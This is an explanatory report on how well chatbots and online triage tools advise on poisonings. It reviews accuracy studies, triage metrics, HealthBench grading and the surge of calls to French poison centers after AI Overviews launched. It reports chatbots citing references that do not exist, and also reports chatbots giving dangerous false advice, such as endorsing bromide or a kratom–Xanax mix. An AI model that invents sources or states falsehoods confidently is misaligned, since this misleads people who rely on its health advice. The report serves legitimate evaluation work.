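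Krichevsky and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may answer lay questions better than clinicians' questions. They base this on a comparison in which raters preferred ChatGPT's replies to doctors' replies on questions that patients had posted in an online forum. They also point out that the raters did not check whether the replies were accurate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot gives the public correct advice.

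*ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child’s Life?*, a 2023 study, comes closer to a worried parent's situation because it tested chatbots on emergencies in children. The researchers wrote 20 pediatric cases and two on basic life support, and gave each case three times to ChatGPT and three times to GPT-4. The models named the right diagnosis in 94 percent of cases but gave correct first-aid instructions in only nine cases, or 45 percent. In three of the 22 cases, they advised parents to use advanced life support, which requires professional training.

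The gap between 94 and 45 percent is a reason to be cautious about exam scores, because a model can identify what is wrong with a child and still give the parent poor instructions. The same could easily happen with a poisoning, where the parent often knows the substance already and mainly needs to know what to do. However, the cases tested were emergencies, and most calls about small children are not. Instructions for a choking child are also longer and harder to get right than advice to wipe out a child's mouth and offer some water.

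Snakebites are another topic closely related to accidental poisoning. *Large language models in patient education*, a review of studies from across medicine, describes a consultation in which ChatGPT-3.5 gave clear first-aid advice for a venomous bite and stressed the need for urgent care. However, some of its information was out of date, and it did not account for regional differences in snakes and their venoms. This would matter more to the doctor choosing an antivenom than to the person bitten, who has to go to hospital anyway.

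All these tests used models from 2023 or a little later, which companies have since replaced several times. Shi and colleagues tested chatbots on vitamin D questions much more recently, in May 2026, and their method of choosing questions would suit poisonings well. They started with 92 candidate questions, based partly on search trends and websites for caregivers, and experts narrowed these to 44. The topic includes vitamin D overdoses and emergency symptoms, so it overlaps a little with a poison center's work. But parents who ask about a vitamin deficiency are usually in no hurry, and the researchers' questions were probably tidier than what a frightened parent would type.

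In *Accuracy, appropriateness, and readability of ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5*, Gupta, Kahlun and colleagues asked both models 23 common questions about children who had just left an emergency department, then asked for each answer again in simpler language. Two pediatric emergency physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. Simplifying an answer is risky because the model has to leave something out and could easily cut a warning about a rare complication. It makes sense for poisoning tests to score simplified answers too, since a parent with a screaming child is quite likely to ask for the short version.

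### False statements and missing warnings

An error rate counts all errors equally, although some could kill a child and others would only waste time. It also helps to separate false statements from omissions. At Hannover, two investigators who had not rated the answers chose the three most clinically important errors made by the physicians and the three made by ChatGPT. The physicians' errors were all omissions, such as not mentioning that two drugs taken together raise the risk of bleeding, while ChatGPT's were all false statements. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. It also recommended a blood-clotting test for monitoring newer anticoagulants, although the test is unsuitable for them.

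These three falsehoods are not equally dangerous. Someone who took insulin for pain could fall into a coma from low blood sugar. A doctor who believed that tazobactam was a sedative would probably just avoid a harmless combination of drugs. A plausible mistake can be more dangerous than an absurd one. The wrong blood test, for example, could lead to an unexpected bleed or clot. Krichevsky and colleagues did not measure potential harm systematically, but they cite a test of 50 drug questions in which raters did. Those raters judged 38 percent of ChatGPT's answers false and found a high risk of severe harm in 26 percent.

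Household products with similar names and packages can have very different contents, so confusing them is an obvious danger in poisonings. A product can also change while its name stays the same. In 2011, American manufacturers began replacing their 100 mg/mL acetaminophen drops for infants with a weaker 32 mg/mL liquid. A chatbot that relied on an old web page could overestimate the dose a baby had swallowed by a factor of about three, and would then most likely send the family to hospital unnecessarily.

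Arithmetic can also go wrong in the opposite direction. In the acetaminophen example above, the 9 kg child weighs about 20 pounds. If the parent writes only "she weighs 20" and the chatbot assumes kilograms, it divides 1,920 mg by 20 and gets 96 mg/kg instead of 213. The division is correct, but the result is less than half the true dose. By the 200 mg/kg standard, this mistake would keep home a child who needs a blood test, and using the wrong threshold can have the same result. Brown and colleagues also noted unsupported recommendations in some of the newer models' answers, so the problem persists in better models.

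Outdated first aid is dangerous for a different reason, because a parent may act on it within seconds. For decades, many American families kept syrup of ipecac at home to make a child vomit after swallowing poison. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised against this in 2003. Vomiting can burn the throat a second time if the child has swallowed drain cleaner, and a drowsy child can inhale the vomit. Most of the text that chatbots learn from comes from the internet, as *AI Medical Diagnosis* explains, and the old advice still appears there alongside the new. None of the tests above measured how often chatbots still recommend vomiting. Researchers could find out with little effort by asking chatbots about a few dozen swallowed substances and counting the answers that recommend it.

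Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence in the reply may be true. Suppose a parent asks about a swallowed button battery, and the chatbot says that most swallowed batteries pass through the body without trouble. This is correct, but a battery stuck in the esophagus can cause severe burns within two hours. Leaving that out could do as much harm as a false statement. Similarly, a reply about acetaminophen could fail to mention that the liver injury shows late.

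Which of these errors a study finds depends on its marking scheme. A scheme that only gives credit for expected points, like the one used for GPT-5.5, will detect a missing warning but not a false addition. One that only penalizes false statements would give the reply about the battery full marks. The Hannover raters counted omissions and false statements together, so their counts can't show how many of the center's "errors" were false. A rubric for poisoning questions should therefore list both the points an answer needs and the claims it must not make, and researchers should report the results for each separately.

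Readers can't check a chatbot's advice against a source it invented. When the Long Island pharmacists asked ChatGPT for references with each answer, it supplied them for only eight answers, and each of the eight lists included references that did not exist. A chatbot with web access can avoid inventing sources but still cite poor ones. In the Spanish exam test by Nogué-Xarau (2024) and two colleagues, only 7.2 percent of Bing's references led to sources in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Citing sources outside PubMed isn't always a fault, because a poison center's web page is a better source for a parent than a journal article. A useful check would be whether the cited page exists, is reliable and supports the advice.

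### Reports of people who came to harm

Reports of actual poisonings can show whether people follow a chatbot's bad answers, while tests can only count those answers. The best-known report concerns a 60-year-old man in Washington state who wanted to remove table salt (sodium chloride) from his diet and replaced it with sodium bromide. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause confusion and hallucinations, and he ended up in hospital. Drummond writes that ChatGPT had told the man the replacement was a good choice.

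The doctors who published the case were more cautious, because they never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer would have passed a test that checked only for false statements. If the man received a similar reply, he may have read a true statement about chemistry as advice about food.

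Drummond also describes a 19-year-old in California who died after combining kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax. By her account, ChatGPT assured him that the combination would "smooth out" his high and ease his nausea, but it slowed his breathing. This would be a plainly false claim about safety and a much worse failure than the bromide reply. However, her account is only a few sentences long, and judging the reply fairly would require the whole conversation, including what he told the chatbot about his doses.

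The French medicines agency has received reports of eight adverse events linked to chatbots. Eight would be alarming if a few thousand people had relied on a chatbot for medical advice, but very few if several million had. Nobody knows how many people asked, so neither these reports nor the American cases can give a rate of harm. The number of adverse events is also uncertain, because a case is recorded only if somebody falls ill, a clinician learns about the chatbot, and the clinician reports it. The records therefore omit parents who followed bad advice without anyone falling ill.

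Good outcomes are just as hard to count. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes one woman whose AI platform referred her to the Poison Help line, but there may be thousands of similar cases that no hospital has written about. Poison centers could collect some of this data by asking every caller whether they had consulted a chatbot first and what it had advised. They would still miss people whom a chatbot had persuaded not to call, who may be at the greatest risk.

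## Whether the chatbot recommends the right level of care

Some researchers score a chatbot's recommended level of care separately from the rest of its answer by comparing it with a reference recommendation. The percentage of matching answers alone does not show whether the chatbot's errors were toward too much care or too little.

In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study of 37 emergency department patients, ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with the physicians about as often as Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions (59 percent of cases versus 62 percent), but its recommendations were unsafe much more often (41 percent versus 14 percent). The rest of Ada's errors were overly cautious, and ChatGPT 3.5 made no errors of that kind.

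### Scoring 800 poison center cases

The best data for working through triage scores on poisonings come not from a chatbot but from PoisonHelp and webPOISONCONTROL, the two fixed-rule tools described earlier. Chary, Reid and Litovitz took 800 low-risk exposures that a poison center had already triaged and entered each one into both tools. They presented the work in a poster, *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree*, at the 2026 meeting of the American College of Medical Toxicology.

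The center kept 740 patients at home and sent 60 to hospital. The tools can also answer "call a poison center", which the table below groups with hospital referrals as "not home".

| Tool's answer | Center said home (740) | Center said hospital (60) |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonHelp: home | 137 | 1 |
| PoisonHelp: not home | 603 | 59 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: home | 496 | 3 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: not home | 244 | 57 |

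PoisonHelp's recommendation matched the center's in 196 cases (24.5 percent), and webPOISONCONTROL's matched in 553 (69.1 percent).

Two other measures, sensitivity and specificity, separate under-triage from over-triage. Sensitivity is the share of hospital cases that a tool does not keep at home, and the rest are under-triaged. It is 98.3 percent (59/60) for PoisonHelp and 95 percent (57/60) for webPOISONCONTROL. Specificity is the share of home cases that a tool keeps at home, and the rest are over-triaged. It is 18.5 percent (137/740) for PoisonHelp and 67 percent (496/740) for webPOISONCONTROL.

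The same table also gives Cohen's kappa, the measure used in the test of GPT-4o and emergency residents. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

The center chose home care in 92.5 percent of cases and PoisonHelp chose it in 17.25 percent. If their answers were unrelated, both would choose home care in 0.925 × 0.1725 = 16.0 percent of cases and both would reject it in 0.075 × 0.8275 = 6.2 percent, for a chance agreement of 22.2 percent. Their observed agreement was 24.5 percent, so κ = (0.245 − 0.222) ÷ 0.778 = 0.03. For webPOISONCONTROL, chance agreement was 60.5 percent and observed agreement was 69.1 percent, so κ = (0.691 − 0.605) ÷ 0.395 = 0.22. Both κ values match the poster's.

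It helps to set the tools beside the two advisers imagined earlier, who give every caller the same answer.

| Adviser | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonHelp | 24.5% | 98.3% | 18.5% | 0.03 |
| webPOISONCONTROL | 69.1% | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.22 |
| Refers everyone | 7.5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Keeps everyone at home | 92.5% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

An adviser who keeps everyone at home gets the highest agreement, and one who refers everyone gets perfect sensitivity. Kappa's main advantage here is that it is zero for both, although it still gives a missed emergency and a needless referral equal weight. Chary and colleagues also report a version of kappa that adjusts for how rare one of the answers is, with values of 0.38 for webPOISONCONTROL and −0.51 for PoisonHelp. But with two categories, this version equals twice the agreement minus one, so the adviser who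 keeps everyone at home would score 0.85. Sensitivity and specificity, reported together, are harder to inflate by giving everyone the same advice.

The tools' sensitivities are also too close to rank. With only 60 hospital cases, the 95 percent Wilson intervals overlap, at about 86 to 98 percent for webPOISONCONTROL and 91 to nearly 100 percent for PoisonHelp. When the tools told users to stay at home, the center would have disagreed at similar rates, in 3 of 499 cases for webPOISONCONTROL and 1 of 138 for PoisonHelp.

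### When the answer is "call a poison center"

The tools differ partly because they collect different information. According to the poster, webPOISONCONTROL collects the amount and the patient's weight, while PoisonHelp collects neither and never recommends an emergency department. In the acetaminophen example above, a tool without the volume or the weight can't safely recommend staying home, so it has to refer the user.

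PoisonHelp's score depends on whether it is an error to tell someone to call the poison center when the center would keep them at home. This advice accounts for 603 of its 604 disagreements. If a call is acceptable in every case, because the specialist will then choose the level of care, PoisonHelp made one mistake in 800 cases, for 99.9 percent agreement. Under the same rule, webPOISONCONTROL made 12 mistakes, keeping three hospital cases at home and sending nine home cases straight to an emergency department, for 98.5 percent agreement. If only an exact match counts, so that a hospital case requires the answer "hospital", agreement falls to 17.1 percent for PoisonHelp and 62.6 percent for webPOISONCONTROL.

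*Reason2Decide* (2025), a study of nurse triage, treats "Call Poison Center Now" as a separate disposition for any suspected or confirmed exposure to a potentially harmful substance. Under that definition, PoisonHelp's usual reply would be right for many of the 740 home cases. A poison center's own staff can't use the category because the caller has already reached them. A chatbot study therefore needs to give "call a poison center" its own column and state how it scored the answer. Unnecessary calls take up specialists' time, but they are a much smaller mistake than leaving a poisoned child at home.

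### Is the center's decision the right standard?

The 800 cases are a favorable sample. The researchers screened 1,274 and excluded 474, including 135 cases of self-harm, 96 with more than one substance and 152 in which the patient was already on the way to hospital. The remaining cases all came from one center, so they reflect its practices. Toxicologists entered the data, and they know which product name to pick and which symptoms matter. A parent reading a label might well get a different answer from the same tool.

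The authors also have a connection to webPOISONCONTROL, one of the tools. National Capital Poison Center runs it, and the poster's contact address is at the center's website, where *Our research* lists earlier papers about the tool. The poster concludes that webPOISONCONTROL is suited to managing minor cases and PoisonHelp to passing them on. Anyone can recalculate the counts from the published details, so the connection matters less for the counts than for the judgments about individual cases.

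webPOISONCONTROL recommended home care for three patients whom the center had sent to hospital. The poster describes two of these referrals as over-triage by the center and the third as a nonurgent psychiatric evaluation. If the two over-triaged patients belonged at home, webPOISONCONTROL's sensitivity rises from 95 to 98.3 percent (57 of 58), and its agreement rises only from 69.1 to 69.4 percent.

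The two corrections may be right, but the poster gives clinical details only for cases in which a tool and the center disagreed, and correcting only those cases can never lower a tool's score. Repeating only the exam questions that Bing had missed creates the same one-way bias. A review of the other 57 hospital referrals might have found more over-triage. Some of the 496 patients for whom both the tool and the center recommended staying home may have needed more care, but the poster reports no outcomes for them.

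Outcomes would also not always show whether a referral was right. The one patient PoisonHelp under-triaged was a toddler who had swallowed an object. An x-ray showed it in the lower abdomen, and the hospital discharged the child. The trip looks unnecessary in hindsight, but before the x-ray nobody could rule out that the object was stuck in the esophagus. It makes more sense to judge a referral by what the specialist knew at the time.

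The center's decisions are therefore a reasonable reference, better than most chatbot studies have, but some will be wrong or at least debatable. Professionals often disagree about triage. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026), nurses matched the physicians' triage level for only 53.1 percent of children in an emergency department, while ChatGPT 4o matched it for 76.1 percent. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with five nurses choosing the correct disposition 94.4 percent of the time on 50 telephone scenarios. The reference for the 800 cases would be sounder if several toxicologists labeled them independently, without seeing the center's or the tools' answers, and could mark two dispositions as acceptable in borderline cases.

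### Few triage results for chatbots on poisonings

Nobody appears to have put these 800 cases to a chatbot, and chatbot tests on poisonings seldom report the level of care separately.

A 2024 study, *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, tested four chatbots on patients' questions about emergencies, including overdose. All four gave dangerous advice or left out critical actions on some questions, at similar rates, and the authors advise against using chatbots for overdose, chest pain or stroke. These results bear a little more directly on level of care, but they don't measure under-triage, because a reply can send a patient to hospital and still recommend something harmful to do on the way.

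The best evidence on chatbot triage therefore comes from other kinds of illness.

### ChatGPT Health and four emergency cases

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran the test from January 9 to 11, within days of the launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care and remarks from other people, which produced 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

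On cases with a single correct level of care, the chatbot chose correctly about 66 percent of the time, calculated from the results for each level. It was right on 93 percent of the cases that needed a doctor within weeks, but it recommended too little care in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6 percent) and too much in 83 of 128 responses to cases that needed only home care (64.8 percent). When it recommended too much care for a home case, it mostly advised scheduling a doctor's visit and never advised going to the emergency department.

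The 51.6 percent figure that news reports concentrated on comes from only four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 responses on asthma and 5 of 32 on ketoacidosis. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged none of the 128 responses. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had difficulty when there was an "element of time".

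OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, not for a verdict on a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the test was, if anything, too easy, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Both points are plausible, so the test could have understated or overstated how well ChatGPT Health performs in normal use.

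Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of OpenAI's objection. They gave the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and other factors, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50 percent. When they kept the patient-style wording but asked for a single-letter answer, the rate was 21 percent.

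The free answers that counted as under-triage typically advised same-day medical care, and a trip to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two language models had to assign each answer to one of the four levels, and they chose "within 24 to 48 hours" for these. Across all 60 vignettes, 60 percent of the free answers were conditional in this way. A clinician who checked a sample also disagreed with some of the reference answers, including the one for asthma.

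This makes 51.6 percent a much weaker estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. ChatGPT Health may still miss them, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it, and the models they did test may have given somewhat different advice in each format. Conditional answers matter for poisonings too. "Go to hospital if she weighs less than 9.6 kg" would be a good reply to the acetaminophen question, but a scale that allows only one level of care per answer can't record it.

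### Newer models on breathing and urology cases

Two studies from the summer of 2026 used more recent models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 respiratory questions in July, a third of which described emergencies. Physicians compared each reply with a five-level reference without knowing which chatbot had written it.

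| Chatbot | Exact match | Weighted kappa | Over-triage | Under-triage | Under-triage of emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 0.92 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 0.89 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 0.84 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 11 of 50 (22%) |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so ChatGPT-5.5 scores 0.92 despite an exact match on only 77.3 percent of questions. Advising a same-day appointment for an emergency counts as a near miss, though the error may be serious for the patient.

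The paper's figures for emergencies don't quite add up. It reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation on 42 of the 50 emergencies and under-triaged four, which leaves four unaccounted for. None of these can be over-triage, because the reference was already the highest level of care. At most two can be missing recommendations, because the paper lists only two replies without one in the whole first round. The other two chatbots' results have similar gaps. If the counts of acceptable answers and missing recommendations are right, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged six to eight of the 50 emergencies (12 to 16 percent).

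*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in Chinese on August 15, 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. The researchers submitted 50 vignettes three times each and sorted the replies into emergency department, outpatient visit or home. Sensitivity for emergencies ranged from 93.3 to 100 percent, and specificity from 96 to 100 percent. These results are very good, and the models are newer than those in every toxicology test above except the one with GPT-5.5.

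The chatbots had more trouble deciding who could stay at home. They recognized between 51.5 and 87.9 percent of the home cases, depending on the model, and otherwise mostly recommended a doctor's visit. Judging by the percentages, there were only 11 such vignettes, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance. About 3 percent of all replies contained an error that the reviewers rated as dangerous.

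Cai and colleagues point out that a chatbot that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50 percent on their test, because half of the vignettes were emergencies. The same chatbot would have scored 7.5 percent on the 800 poison center cases.

Models have scored lower on real patients than on vignettes. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared seven models with physicians' decisions on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best of them, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians' five-level rating in 61.7 percent of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.467. The gap has several possible causes, because the models were older than those in the respiratory and urology tests and the task was to rank patients who had already arrived.

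Users are unlikely to spot a chatbot's mistake from its stated confidence. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots to rate their confidence, and they gave high ratings for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

### From symptoms to substances

The difficulty with home cases probably extends to poisonings, where it would matter more because most exposures in small children can be managed at home. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health over-triaged home cases in 95.3 percent of responses when it had only symptoms and history, compared with 34.4 percent when it also had findings such as test results, which a parent at home would not have. Users seem to adopt this caution. In a trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, laypeople correctly identified 16.3 percent of self-care cases before consulting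 ChatGPT and 8.1 percent afterward. With Ada, the share rose from 13.1 to 36.9 percent.

Making chatbots follow fixed guidelines may reduce over-triage, which means recommending more urgent care than a case needs. Janiszewski and colleagues found that language models over-triaged up to half of 50 telephone scenarios when asked directly. A system that made the model choose a nurses' telephone guideline and work through its questions over-triaged at most 2 percent. Poison centers' written protocols could serve the same purpose. However, 50 scenarios are too few to establish how often such a system would miss an emergency.

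Remarks from other people could also influence advice about poisonings. A parent might easily write that the grandmother thinks the child is fine. In the Mount Sinai study's borderline cases, the recommended level of care changed in 13.3 percent of responses when the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance, and in 3.3 percent when it didn't. According to the abstract, most of the changes were toward less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40, too small to show a pattern.

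The good results on classic emergencies are harder to apply to poisonings. A chatbot may give the right advice about a swallowed button battery as reliably as it does about a stroke, because so many web pages carry the same warning. But acetaminophen is harmless at the usual dose, so the name alone doesn't indicate an emergency. The danger depends on facts other than symptoms, such as the dose, the child's weight and the time since the exposure.

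Poison triage often requires predicting how sick a child who looks well will become, whereas symptom triage is mostly about how sick the patient is now. BMJ Best Practice advises observing every child with a suspected toxic ingestion, even one without symptoms, typically for at least six hours. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a warning sign in the laboratory results but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. If a chatbot reasoned the same way about a toddler who was playing happily an hour after a large dose of acetaminophen, it would recommend home care for a child who needed a blood test.

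The time scale would also have to be shorter. "See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" suits many illnesses, but the antidote for acetaminophen works best within about eight hours of the overdose. Even advice to see a doctor "today" could come too late for that if the parent found the empty bottle in the evening.

Researchers could test for this mistake with pairs of messages about the 9 kg child who drank 1,920 mg of acetaminophen two hours ago. In one message the child is vomiting, and in the other she is playing with her brother. By the 200 mg/kg standard, she needs the same blood test in both cases. A chatbot that sends her to hospital only when she is vomiting is relying on how she looks instead of on the dose.

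## Referral to poison centers and emergency services

Parents need to know whom to contact as well as what level of care is recommended. The simplest way to score the referral is to check whether the reply names a poison center, a doctor or an ambulance service. But a chatbot can pass that check by ending every reply with "call a poison center", and French poison centers say such advice has flooded their phone lines since July 2026.

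### The parts of a referral

A test can score whether a reply gives a referral, which service it names, whether the number is right for the user's country, how early the referral comes, and whether it applies in every case or only if the user sees certain signs.

The right service depends mainly on the patient's condition. Pourquoi Docteur's *Dans quelles circonstances faut-il s'adresser à un centre antipoison ?* tells French readers to call 15 or 112 in an emergency and a poison center if the patient is stable, which is much the same rule as Americans get. A parent who calls a poison center first for an unconscious child loses time, because the center has no ambulance to send.

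Poison center phone numbers differ between countries. The United States and Switzerland (145) each have a single national number, but France has eight regional centers, each with its own number. A chatbot can't choose the right number from the language of a question alone, since someone who writes in French could be in Lyon, Geneva or Montreal.

AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results, have also given out wrong phone numbers. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) describes a man who tried to call a cruise line's customer service and reached scammers instead. According to DCOD's *Google AI Overviews désormais utilisé pour des arnaques* (2026), scammers plant such numbers on little-visited websites, and AI Overviews picks them up from there. Neither article mentions a false number for a poison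 center, but researchers could check for one in seconds.

The position of the referral matters because people in a hurry may not read to the end. If a child is having a seizure, the ambulance number belongs in the first line. The overviews collected in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) averaged 283 words, so a referral in the last sentence would come after roughly a minute of reading. Google's general health disclaimer comes even later. According to HotNews.ro's *Google, acuzat că pune utilizatorii în pericol*, the Guardian found that users see it only after clicking "Show more", in small pale type below the text. Google replied that the summaries themselves often mention medical help where appropriate.

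The conditions a chatbot gives for calling a poison center or emergency services can be precise or vague. With "Call if he starts coughing or drooling," a parent knows which symptoms to watch for. "Call if you are worried" is hardly a condition, because a parent who asks about a possible poisoning is already worried.

Scoring only whether a chatbot gives a referral is similar to reporting sensitivity without specificity, and it can hide serious errors. In a hypothetical test, three parents in France each send a message. One child has eaten a yogurt a day past its date, another has chewed an unknown berry and looks well, and a third has taken some of a grandparent's tablets and won't wake up. The reference answers are no referral for the first child, a poison center for the second, and 15 or 112 for the third. A chatbot that sends all three parents to a poison center gets full marks because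 it never omits a referral, but it is right only about the berry, and its worst mistake is not telling the third parent to call 15 or 112.

### How HealthBench scores emergency referrals

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, handles this better. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The language model GPT-4.1 judges which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible total.

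Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's seven themes. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 482 conversations in it. The physicians' majority verdict puts 453 of them in a single category: 139 are emergencies, 134 are not, and 180 are conditional, meaning the answer depends on a fact the user hasn't given. A good reply to a conditional case either says when the person would need immediate care or asks for the missing fact.

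With the cases divided this way, a chatbot cannot score well by referring everyone to emergency care. One that always recommended immediate emergency care would match the physicians in 139 of 453 cases (31 percent), and one that always gave conditional advice would match them in 180 (40 percent). However, all three categories concern emergency care, and none is specific to poison centers, which are often the right service for a child who has swallowed something.

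A language model is a reasonable grader only if it grades roughly as physicians do. OpenAI checked this on 29,511 replies for which physicians had supplied 60,896 grades. It used macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on "met" and "not met" so that a grader who always says "met" scores poorly. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the replies and got 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 that physicians scored against one another.

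The check covers only 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade 41,180 criteria, of which 35,028 were specific to one conversation, so the check is weaker evidence about the grading of those. It is stronger evidence about the grading of referral, which is the subject of a consensus criterion.

Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google's American search page between September 16 and 18, 2026. On the 413 emergency-referral questions, the overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency 94.9 percent of the time (95 percent Wilson interval about 92 to 97), but across all questions they earned only 38.2 percent of the available points. On the riskiest questions, good referrals raised the score for accuracy and completeness, which fell from 52.4 to 35.9 percent when the researchers removed the criteria about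 seeking care. The 94.9 percent combines all three categories of referral question, so it doesn't show whether the other 21 or so replies were too urgent or not urgent enough. It also doesn't separate poisonings from other emergencies.

You et al. provide some evidence on the direction of the errors. In September 2026, they asked five models to place each of the 453 conversations in one of the three categories. Four were general-purpose models, and the fifth, Jev, only assigns probabilities to fixed options. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

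| Model | Emergencies recognized (of 139) | Conditional cases sent straight to emergency care (of 180) | Nonemergencies labeled conditional (of 134) | Nonemergencies sent straight to emergency care (of 134) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 137 | 30 | 37 | 3 |
| Jev | 133 | 21 | 61 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 131 | 27 | 58 | 1 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 134 | 42 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 135 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

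The models rarely sent nonemergencies straight to emergency care, but they labeled 28 to 49 percent of them conditional. In a written reply, that label would probably become a sentence such as "seek emergency care if…". One such sentence does little harm, but repeated over millions of searches, it could lead to many phone calls. However, the models only picked from options, with step-by-step reasoning off or minimal, so their written replies might be more or less cautious.

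The most recent scores come from later versions of the benchmark and are of little use for judging referral. HealthBench Professional uses clinician-style chats, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*. Such chats are a poor substitute for a parent's question about a berry. In AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional*, a ranking updated on October 21, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 69.2 percent, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 at 66 percent. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first of three models with 33.1 after an adjustment for reply length. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard* doesn't record who ran that test.

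### The French surge in calls

Google launched AI Overviews in France on July 23, 2026 (July 22, according to one report). They were already running in Germany and Spain in March, when DCOD noted that France did not have them. The fullest account of what followed is a dispatch by the news agency AFP, which Tahiti Infos published on November 26 as *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026).

In July and August, calls to poison centers rose by 22 percent in Toulouse, 33 percent in Lyon, 51 percent in Bordeaux and 78 percent in Marseille. Katharina von Fabeck, a doctor who runs the Marseille center according to AFP, later put the increase there at 140 percent. Calls to the Paris center, which ordinarily handles about 40,000 poisoning cases a year, at times more than doubled.

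Jérôme Langrand, who heads the Paris poison center, says that callers mention having consulted Google or ChatGPT in at least half of the calls. Some apologize for calling about something they consider trivial, but say the AI frightened them and gave them the number. They ask about moldy food, a yogurt that expired the day before, or a salad with a slug in it. Clubic reports that staff have started to speak of "AI calls". Some of these are more serious, such as one from a patient who asked whether to stop taking a mood stabilizer.

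Nicolas Simon, a professor at the Marseille center, says in Cybernews' *Google AI is flooding French poison control centers with panic calls* that it can take at least ten minutes to tell someone that nothing is seriously wrong. At night a single clinician answers the calls. Von Fabeck reports 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 in the evening. At ten minutes each, those calls would keep nearly seven people constantly on the phone. In SeniorActu's *Champignons identifiés par l'IA*, Simon gives a lower evening peak of about 15 calls an hour, which would still occupy two or three people. The two figures may describe different weeks, or one may include callers who never got through.

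The main danger is that urgent calls have to wait. The Marseille center has one line, which emergency and intensive care doctors also use, for instance when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. Von Fabeck warns that waiting could have grave consequences for such patients. Clubic reports that serious cases already face long delays. Neither report describes a patient harmed by a delay or gives current waiting times. The strain on staff is better documented. Two doctors have left the Paris center, nurses are on sick leave, and medical and pharmacy students are helping out.

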